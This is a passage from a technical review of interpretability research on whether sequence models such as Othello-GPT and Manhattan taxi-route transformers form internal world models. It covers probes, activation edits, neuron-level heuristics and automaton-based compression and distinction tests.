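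### "Mine" and "yours"

The earlier linear probes did poorly because the tester had labeled the discs by color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes were right on 90.9% of squares at the first layer and 99.6% at the seventh, whereas linear probes trained on black and white never got above 75%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same jump in a network they trained themselves.

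A little algebra explains the difference. For a filled square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The color $c$, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but cannot multiply them, and neither one alone gives the color. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. So the original probes probably computed something that the network had not, but only the small step of converting one set of labels to another.

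The new labels also suit the game better because its rules are the same for both players. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one rule for legal moves, instead of one for Black and another for White.

A failed probe may therefore show only that the tester looked for the wrong thing, a danger Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". In the town, for example, a network might represent the church as ahead of or behind the driver, rather than north or south. A linear probe for north and south would then fail, because the conversion requires multiplying by the driver's heading, which a linear probe cannot do. Before concluding that a world model is absent, a tester has to try several descriptions of the state, and should run the same controls on each, since a long enough search may turn up a good score by chance.

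### Editing the board

Suppose that, at some point in a game, there is a white disc on E6, and we want to see what the network would predict if the disc were black. Li and colleagues ran the network up to a middle layer and took the activations $x$ at the latest move. They then repeatedly adjusted the activations:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ is a penalty that is high when the probe's output for $x$ does not match the edited board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The procedure is the same one used to train a network, except that it changes the activations instead of the parameters. Once the probe's output for E6 was "black", they put the new activations back and ran the next layer. That layer partly restored the white disc because it also used activations they had not edited, so they repeated the edit there and at every later layer.

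Finally, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most likely moves and counted an error for each illegal move on that list and each legal move missing from it. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but a much simpler edit. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a fixed vector, taken from the linear probe, to the activations at each layer.

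| Edit | Study | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, boards that legal play can reach | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, boards that legal play cannot reach | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

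These results are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. Changing that representation would have made no difference if the network didn't use it, and edits that merely damaged the network would have made its predictions worse instead of fitting them to another specific board. The unreachable boards are especially strong evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network cannot have stored continuations for them.

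A network can also contain information about the state without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer version of Othello-GPT that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the bigger networks, where accuracy was 91%. But editing the network's representation of the board did not change its predictions in the right way. Someone using only a probe would have credited this network with a world model it does not appear to use. Four layers were enough to give results similar to those for eight.

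### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can produce activations that the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, and built a small example of how the results can mislead. Their network sorts inputs into classes A and B using three units, the third of which is inactive on every ordinary input. To turn a B into an A, they added the average difference between the classes to the activations. The network then answered "A" for both B inputs, but it gave one of those answers only because the edit had switched on the third unit. A tester who saw only the answers would think they had found how the network normally recognizes an A.

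This worry seems smaller for Othello. A stray unit can easily switch a network between two answers, but it is unlikely to produce the legal moves on a thousand different boards unless it also depends on the board. The network's predictions may still follow the board when an edit makes large changes at many layers, but depend partly on other cues in ordinary play.

The translation between activations and state also has to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can appear to implement any algorithm, even when tested with interventions. They also tested language models with random parameters on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. The models could not do the task, yet interventions through a complex translation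 had the predicted effect 100% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence than the original one, because their edit is a single addition.

Both Othello studies edited one square at a time and looked only at the next move. A network with separate models of the left and right halves of the board might pass most such tests and fail only where a line of discs crosses the middle. Looking one move ahead also tests how well the network models the state more than how well it models the transitions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for networks that simulate an environment step by step. A single edit must produce the whole later sequence of events that the new state implies, and do so better than random edits and edits toward the wrong target. It should also leave unrelated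 parts of the state unchanged.

### When deleting information changes nothing

Many researchers delete what the probe found, instead of replacing one state with another, and see whether performance drops. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many features of Sudoku puzzles, mazes and other visual puzzles from a network that solves them. But removing the activation directions the probes relied on did about as little harm as removing random directions. This might mean that the network has the information but doesn't use it, though the result alone doesn't establish that.

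*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this does not follow. A network might store the same bit $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, with a probe that reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read the bit perfectly from the second copy. In small networks trained to track a changing state, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked.

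Jiang then removed one direction after another until linear probes did no better than chance or he reached a fixed limit. On two of the tasks, including tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy when he deleted a single direction. After the fuller deletion, networks lost between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, compared with under 4% when he deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting only one direction would have wrongly suggested that the networks did not use the state.

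Even the fuller deletion can miss some of the information. One of Jiang's networks still solved its task when linear probes could no longer read the answer at the edited layer. So an edit that has no effect is weak evidence against a world model unless the tester has checked that the information is gone.

### The same claim in seven kinds of network

Most of this work used small networks of a single design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so learning to predict legal moves does not depend on one architecture.

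When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move were as easy as the first, the expected rate would be at most about 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the gap to the difficulty of looking further ahead. The models could also be updating the board less reliably than their one-move scores suggest, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

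Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear mapping that would align one model's activations with another's, rather than by training probes for the board. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies had provided.

That claim seems too strong. Two networks can have similar activations because both track the board, but also because both record which squares have been played or make the same mistake. The aligned models had also learned from only 20,000 games each, and they still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time on the synthetic games, so what they shared was not enough to make them follow the rules. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the activations to see whether the shared structure affects the moves. The study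 extends the behavioral result to more architectures, but the evidence that a network uses a board still comes mainly from the interventions.

### Looking for part of a model

An average score for a probe or an edit can hide a partial model. After Li and colleagues flipped a disc, an average of 0.12 errors per position remained. Each wrong move on the network's list leaves out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 60 of the 1,000 test positions can have contained any. Errors in positions with nothing in common would look like ordinary noise, while the same number of errors in positions that all involved one edge of the board would suggest a region where the network does not use the board properly.

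According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Othello-GPT usually updates its representation of the board first and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find legal moves with simpler rules that do not need the whole board.

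Researchers disagree about how much the network still uses its board representation late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked mostly in the early game and in the middle layers, and suggested that the network might rely only on surface statistics later. Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30 and still cut the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which may explain the difference. The network probably still uses the board representation to choose late moves but also has other ways to find them.

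One can also sort the results by how recently a square changed. Li and colleagues found that probes of moderate size read a square best when it had been in its current state for a while, but not too long. They suggest that the network takes time to represent a change and later begins to lose it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) separates the results by kind of state, using a different probe for each position and velocity in simulated physical systems such as a pendulum. A network that tracked positions but not velocities would have a coarse model, which an average over all the probes could easily hide.

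The closest experiment to the problem of fragmented models is in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained networks on a mixture of two games that use the same squares but different rules. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a legal move need only be next to one of the player's own discs. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

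Chawla and colleagues found that, in such a network, a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board of either variant almost as well as the variant's own probe. The network appears to store both games' boards in a common format, rather than keeping a separate model for each game, and to have a small mechanism that determines which rules apply.

The variant in which discs disappear was an exception. The probe read its board accurately in typical games, but accuracy fell to 67% on lists of moves that were also legal in ordinary Othello. On those lists, the probe for the ordinary Othello board was right 99% of the time. A sensible explanation is that a list legal in both games almost certainly comes from Othello, so the network predicts well by treating it that way. Of 20 million games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. Before concluding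 from a low score that a network's model has a gap, a tester should check whether the missing state would have helped the network to predict.

Rare cases can also matter much more than their effect on an average suggests. Chawla and colleagues disabled the mechanism that chooses between ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips. The probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

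In the imaginary town, a tester would begin by scoring probes and edits separately for Oldtown and Newtown. That would reveal a network that had a map of only one district. It might not reveal the network with two conflicting maps, because a probe is trained to predict the true state. That network's Newtown map places Oldtown to the south, when it is really to the west. If the tester trains a probe in Newtown to read the direction of Oldtown, the label is always "west", so the probe learns to output "west" when the network represents "south" and gets a perfect score despite the network's mistake.

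A better test is to train the probe on one district and use it in the other, as Chawla and colleagues did with their two games. If the network has one map, a probe trained to read "west" in Oldtown should usually also work in Newtown. A failure would not prove that the maps conflict, because the network might store the same kind of map in two formats. Chawla and colleagues found a case like this when they trained a network on ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled names for the squares. The probes for the two versions looked unrelated, but a single rotation of the activations made them match almost exactly.

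An edit can show whether a network has one map stored in two formats or two conflicting maps. For example, a driver in Oldtown may be heading to the Oldtown market when we change the network's record of the driver's position to a corner in Newtown. A network with one accurate map should now direct the driver to the bridge, whatever format it uses. A network with the two conflicting maps should send the driver south along the riverbank. Both networks should respond correctly if we instead change the recorded position from one Oldtown corner to another, so only edits that cross the river can distinguish them.

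## Taking a network apart to see how it tracks the state

Probes and edits indicate that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses it to choose moves. They don't show how the network works out the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined the network's individual parts to find out. Their best guess was that it uses many independent heuristics, each covering a small part of the board.

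Each layer of a transformer combines attention, which draws on earlier positions, with units called *neurons*. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons per layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations at the current position and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed vector to them. We can therefore read a neuron as a rule, with the weights as its condition and the vector as its consequence. Comparing the vector with the directions that a linear probe uses shows which squares the neuron pushes toward "mine" or "theirs" (labeled "yours" in the earlier probes).

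### A rule about four squares

A research note by one of the group, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces a single rule through the network. It starts from a position where the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs" after the first layer, and correctly read "theirs" after the second. A large part of the change came from one neuron in the second layer, which shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

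The rule makes sense because A4 is on the edge of the board and the other three squares run inward from it. A disc played on A4 has to trap at least one opposing disc, and the trapped discs often lie on that line. They take the color of the player who has just moved, so they are "theirs" to the player about to move. But the trapped discs can also lie along the edge or on a diagonal, and the rule does not account for those cases.

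The network uses the list of moves to determine whether B4 is occupied. A neuron in the first layer switches the rule off unless B4 appears earlier in the list. This works because a filled square never becomes empty again.

The rule's neuron fired in 44 of 50 games when a player took A4. In the other six, B4 or C4 was still empty. In 37 of the 44 games, B4 and C4 were both "theirs" after the move. In the remaining seven, at least one of them was "mine", so the rule pushed it the wrong way.

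The network corrected all seven mistakes by the fifth layer. In one game, the probe's output for C4 was "theirs" after the third layer, unclear after the fourth, and correctly "mine" after the fifth. The note does not trace which neurons made the corrections.

The rule explains only 20% to 25% of the change at C4 in the original example. It applies only to A4, so the network needs other neurons for the same situation one square along the edge. Lin and colleagues found that the probe's readings often moved back and forth between layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are each usually but not always right.

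### From the board to legal moves

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns in which a line of discs makes a move to a particular square legal, and looked for neurons that detect them.

They scored each neuron by *F1*, which combines precision (how often the pattern is there when the neuron fires) and recall (how often the neuron fires when the pattern is there):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

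Treated as a detector of games in which B4 and C4 both end up as "theirs", the A4 neuron has a precision of 84% (37/44), a recall of 100%, and an F1 of 0.91. The neurons that detect legal moves are much more exact. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons with an F1 above 0.99 that each respond to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns. Counting all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

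The true coverage is probably higher, because the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four center squares, which are full from the start, so nobody can move there. The two figures would be about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

A neuron may detect a pattern without affecting the prediction, so Lin and colleagues also used *ablation*, disabling part of the network to see what changes. Disabling a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03 points. A typical position has about ten legal moves, each with a probability of about 10%, so one neuron has a modest but specific effect. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the matching move by 15 points. Those neurons apparently suppress moves, perhaps because training on random legal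 moves rewards the network for giving all legal moves equal probability.

Lin and colleagues called their report interim and said they could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which Karvonen and Rager also worked on, tested the account more systematically. It fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Replacing such neurons with their trees, one layer at a time, left the network's accuracy high, but removing them reduced it sharply.

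The same study disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a diagonal. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions where that pattern was present, compared with 9.4% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do have the specific role their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, which suggests that the network has other ways to find it.

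Jim Maar (2025) tried to extend the account in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, but failed. He expected to find neurons that each flip the discs on one particular line. He assigned neurons to such rules, then disabled every neuron except those whose rules applied to the current move. The remaining neurons predicted the network's flips no better than using no neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as relevant that the test disabled few of them. Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The evidence is weak because he tested only one kind of rule and warns that his code may contain a bug, but it suggests that the A4 neuron may not be typical of how the network updates the board.

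### Eight layers for sixty moves

Readers of the 2024 report replied that a network of this design could hardly work any other way. A person following a game updates the board after each move, but a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. If working out the flips for one move took one layer, Othello-GPT's eight layers could replay only eight moves, and a game can last 60, as *From States to Dynamics* (2026) notes.

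The colors on the board depend on earlier flips, so a component that worked out flips would need its own past results as input, and a transformer cannot feed those results back into it. Each position therefore has to pass an unfinished estimate of the board to the next. One reader thought that combining many heuristics might be close to the best this architecture can do.

Maar found a mechanism that fits this description. Many attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, seem to copy each disc's color from the network's estimates at previous moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network had a disc's color wrong after one move and corrected it after the next by drawing on an earlier move that had flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the colors after the attention step 81.8% of the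 time. The mechanism works in much the same way for every square, so it isn't a list of special cases, though different heads handle different regions of the board.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) provides some further support. It trained a "myopic" version of Othello-GPT, in which the computation at each position is trained only to improve the next prediction, not later ones. A probe found a much weaker representation of the board in that network. We would expect this if the board depends on estimates passed between positions, but the myopic network also trained less stably and performed worse, which could explain the result by itself.

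Another reader questioned whether local rules imply that the network has no algorithm. A typical program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and directions and checks each line. If a machine ran all these checks at once, an observer would see many small tests that looked unrelated, even though a few lines of code had generated them. On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates all the rules.

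By that standard, the neurons that detect legal moves look fairly algorithmic. The one-sentence definition of a legal move generates all 1,036 patterns, and the network has detectors for nearly all of those that can occur. The A4 rule is different because it doesn't follow from the rules of Othello. It is an approximation that works because other parts of the network correct its errors.

Even if we can describe the detectors briefly, the network may not use the pattern we describe. Training could have produced each detector separately, in which case the network would have to learn the same pattern again for every new square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) suggests that at least the network's representation of the board is more systematic. The paper treats square and color as separate factors and finds structure shared by the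 individual probes for the 64 squares.

### Shortcuts

How much can a shallow network do without replaying every step? Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this for finite automata, the systems of states and transitions that Vafa and colleagues also used. Liu and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a way to compute the states exactly with far fewer layers than there are steps. One always exists. Each input amounts to a function $f$ that turns any state into the next one, and functions can be combined in any grouping:

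$$f_4 \circ f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1 = (f_4 \circ f_3) \circ (f_2 \circ f_1).$$

A network can combine neighboring pairs of moves in one layer, then pairs of those pairs in the next. Sixty moves need only six layers, because $2^6 = 64$.

Othello-GPT has too few activations to use this general construction, even if its eight layers are enough. The number of activations the construction needs grows with the number of states, and *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that Othello has $10^{28}$ states. Othello-GPT has 512 activations at each position, so it has to use the particular structure of the game instead.

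The state is easy to track in some domains. In the two-district town, a driver who goes five blocks east and two blocks west, in any order, ends up three blocks east of the start. A network can find the driver's position by counting moves, without representing the corners in between.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every system, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorized them.

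The networks did worse on other kinds of sequences. When the task was to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, accuracy fell if the sequences were longer than in training or had a different proportion of 1s. The network probably counts the 1s and applies what it has learned about each count, so it does badly on counts it has rarely seen. Such a network works out the state correctly from the count, which is not itself the state, but only over a limited range of counts. Someone who didn't know that the limit depended on the count could mistake this for a fragmented model.

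Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for shortcuts inside language models they had trained to follow the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The distance into the sequence at which a probe could read the order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it would if the model combined the rearrangements in pairs. If the model worked step by step, each extra layer would add only one step. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, but caution that their tests can rule out an algorithm more easily than confirm one.

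Some of the models first tracked whether the overall rearrangement was equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps, a heuristic that rules out half of the possible orders. They then found the exact order with a version of the pairing method. The order of the training examples alone could determine whether a model used the heuristic.

The models that used the heuristic generally did worse on long sequences. Beyond a certain length, they no longer gave the right order but could still tell whether it was odd or even. At those lengths, they had a coarse world model that distinguished only odd orders from even ones. So the same network can have an exact world model on short sequences and a coarse one on longer sequences.

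Depth also sets a theoretical limit on state tracking. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can track the order of five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements. The limit doesn't rule out an exact model of Othello, because a game has at most 60 moves. It also doesn't apply to a language model that writes out intermediate steps, since each step gives the model another pass through its layers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which rooms were swapped. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one.

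Other architectures avoid the problem by carrying a state forward from one item to the next. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that some of these networks learned to track rearrangements from records of running code, while transformers still failed. Finding heuristics in a transformer may therefore be better evidence about transformers than about whether the domain can be modeled from its sequences.

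### Sums from rough rules

Rough rules can also produce exact answers in general-purpose language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four of them complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's success with each operation. One neuron raised the probability of every answer between 150 and 180 when the true answer was in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single rule picks out 158, but it can become the most likely answer if enough rules raise its probability.

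The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems where that type applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer less strongly, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the mistakes.

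Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorized sums. They acknowledge that they chose the rule categories themselves, so these might reflect how people describe numbers more than how the network represents them.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a much more compact account of addition. It reports that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

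Both accounts could be right. A neuron that reads one part of a helix would fire for a range of numbers, or for every tenth number, and would look like a separate heuristic to someone studying it by itself. Researchers haven't settled whether both are right, but because they could be, we can't tell whether a network has a general method by counting neurons that follow simple rules.

### One board or several

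If a network relies on many local rules, its mistakes should be local too. It can track one edge of the board correctly and another incorrectly, and what it learns about one square may not help with the next. Such a network could have a fragmented world model, but whether it does depends on what happens when its rules conflict.

In the seven games where the A4 rule misfired, the network had resolved the conflict by the fifth layer. The rules had all contributed to the same representation of B4 and C4, which ended up with one color for each square. A system can have thousands of rules that are each sometimes wrong and still represent a single consistent board.

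*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also checked for a second board. After the sixth layer, linear probes read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers deleted the directions that the probes used for each square and trained new probes, which did no better than random guessing. In Jiang's experiments, new probes had recovered the state after a similar deletion, so their failure here is meaningful evidence that Othello-GPT has no spare copy of the board, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. This result makes it less likely that separate groups of rules maintain rival boards.

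In the two-district town, two networks might have the same number of rules. In one, every rule updates the same record of the driver's position. In the other, the Oldtown rules update one record and the Newtown rules another, and nothing transfers the position between the records when the driver crosses the river. We could tell the networks apart by tracing which record each rule updates, but not by counting the rules.

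Because the network represents each square separately, errors on several squares of a single board could still add up to a position that no legal game could produce. Lin and colleagues suggested examining the network's rare illegal predictions to see whether they come from unusual positions that its heuristics handle badly. Researchers could also check whether the errors depend on the order of the moves. If two games reach the same board with the same player to move, but the heuristics correct their mistakes in only one of them, the network will treat the same position as two different ones.

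## Testing whether routes and games fit one map

A tester can also use a network's outputs alone to check whether it treats one position as two. The tester gives the network two lists of moves that lead to the same Othello board, or two routes that end at the same street corner, and compares the next moves it allows after each. Vafa and colleagues turned this comparison into a set of scores and applied them to the Manhattan taxi networks, Othello-GPT and several large language models.

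### When two histories amount to one state

The method comes from the theory of finite automata. Besides its states $Q$ and transition function $\delta$, an automaton has a finite alphabet of tokens $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. It is *deterministic* if the current state and a token together determine the next state. Vafa and colleagues count every state except "reject" as accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the legal sequences, which make up its *language* $L$. The Manhattan automaton has a state for each pair of current intersection and destination, plus an end state. With 4,580 intersections, there are $4{,}580^2$ such pairs, which gives about 21 million states.

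The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, concerns when two histories amount to the same state. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations $x$ are legal after both:

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x \in \Sigma^*:\ (s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L).$$

According to the theorem, a finite automaton for $L$ exists exactly when this relation sorts all histories into finitely many groups. The smallest such automaton has one state per group, so for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

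That continuation may have to be longer than one move. From two neighboring corners in the middle of Oldtown, one directly north of the other, a driver can go in any direction. But "north, north" is legal only from the southern corner, because from the northern one it leads off the grid. Testing only the next turn would not distinguish the two corners.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose next-token predictions are exactly right after every history is also right about continuations of any length. Nearly right is another matter, as their Connect-4 example shows. The state is the number of disks in each of seven columns that hold $n$ disks each, so there are $(n+1)^7$ combinations, and in $n^7$ of them no column is full. The predictor that ignores the board makes no illegal suggestion in those states. Their share is

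$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7,$$

which is 99.3% for columns a thousand disks high but only 34% for an ordinary board with six rows. The predictor's high score comes from the height of the columns.

### Compression and distinction

*Compression* means treating two histories that lead to the same state as having the same possible continuations. To test it in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues picked a current intersection and a destination at random. They walked randomly backward from the current intersection twice, for the same number of steps, to get two histories ending there. The network then generated 30 continuations of the first history, each running to the end of the ride and using only tokens with a probability above a cut-off of $\epsilon = 0.01$. The pair of histories passes if every token in all 30 continuations also has a probability above 0.01 after the second history, and otherwise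 scores zero.

*Distinction* means treating two histories that lead to different states as having different possible continuations. Here the tester picks two states $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a history $s_1$ or $s_2$ leading to each. The *boundary* between the states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, such as "north, north" for the two Oldtown corners. The network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Write $B_W$ for the true boundary and $B_m$ for the network's, $D_W$ for everything legal from $q_1$ but not $q_2$, and $D_m$ for everything the network accepts after $s_1$ but not $s_2$. Then

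$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues estimated the true boundary from continuations five moves long and the network's boundary from 30 samples, then averaged both measures over 1,000 pairs of states.

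A tester needs both the compression and recall scores. The Connect-4 predictor accepts every continuation after every history, so it scores perfectly on compression but zero on recall. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in a taxi network early in training. After 200 updates, it scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

The two scores measure how well a network matches the true automaton, which is not quite the same as whether its answers are consistent with each other. The networks in the two-district town show what the scores can miss. The one that treats the town as a row of eight places would compress well but fail to distinguish corners on the same north–south street. The one with the misplaced bridge has a single coherent map but would fail some compression tests, because it places a driver who crossed the bridge a block away from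 one who started in Newtown when both are at the same corner. The network with two conflicting maps could pass these tests if the driver's current corner determined which map it used, since both histories would then lead to the same wrong directions back to Oldtown. It would fail only if the driver's history affected the choice of map, for instance if drivers who started in Oldtown stayed on the Oldtown map after crossing.

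### Manhattan

The taxi records, from early 2014, give only each ride's start and end points, so Vafa and colleagues generated the routes. The first training set had 2.9 million sequences and used the shortest path for each ride. The second had 31 million and used shortest paths computed after randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks, with the stopping point of each walk as its destination. Every route had fewer than 100 turns, and the training and test data shared no start-destination pairs.

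| Network | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

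All three trained networks look as if they have a map by the first two measures. On the other measures, the shortest-path networks do badly, while the random-walk network distinguishes states almost perfectly but fails to compress half of the time.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps the intersections in their true places and follows each route along real streets for as long as it can. When a route takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds a false street in that direction, leading to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the route continue longest. An intersection can have at most one street in each direction and four in total. The algorithm leaves out any route that cannot fit within these limits, as it did with 1,987 of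 the random-walk network's routes. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and many streets that could exist only as flyovers.

Vafa and colleagues ran a control to test whether a few transcription errors could have produced such a map. About 20% of the random-walk network's routes were invalid, so they took valid routes and changed the label of a random turn in 20% of them. The map drawn from these corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan, with far fewer false streets. They concluded that the network did not have a correct map obscured by a few transcription errors.

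Finally, the researchers forced detours by replacing the network's choice at each turn, with some fixed probability, with a random legal one. With replacements at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest paths completed 69% of its rides, down from 99%. At 10% of turns, it completed 8%. A shortest path in the training data has about 38 turns, so at 1% per turn, about 32% of rides would include at least one replacement, close to the 31% that failed. Almost any detour seems to have been enough to ruin a route, as one would expect from a network that stores and adjusts routes.

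The random-walk network completed 97% of rides when half of its turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were. When the replacement was always the legal turn the network ranked lowest, it completed 93% and 51%. A network that had only memorized routes could not do this, because after a few such turns it would be on a path that almost certainly appeared nowhere in the training data.

### What a compression score of one half means

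A score of 0.50 sounds as if the network gets half of its continuations wrong. But a pair of histories has to agree on all 30 continuations to pass. If each continuation independently agrees with probability $p$, the expected score is $p^{30}$, and

$$0.977^{30} \approx 0.50.$$

So the score is compatible with about 98% agreement per continuation. If a continuation has 80 moves, one disagreement in about 3,500 moves would be enough to produce that score. Compression is also a harder test than the recall part of distinction, which uses continuations of five moves. When Vafa and colleagues limited compression to a single move, the random-walk network scored 100%.

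The same 0.50 would also result if the network compressed perfectly in half of all states and always failed in the other half. Rare, scattered errors would suggest that the network has a good map but uses it slightly unreliably, whereas complete failure in half of the states could mean that large parts of the map are missing or contradict each other.

Random errors left the map nearly intact in the control, so the network probably doesn't just mislabel turns. But changing one label is a mild error. The rest of the route still follows real streets from the next corner, so the algorithm can repair it with one short false street. If a network gets the driver's position wrong and continues from a corner five blocks away, the algorithm may need a long false street or several. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the network has a good map and sometimes misplaces the driver on it.

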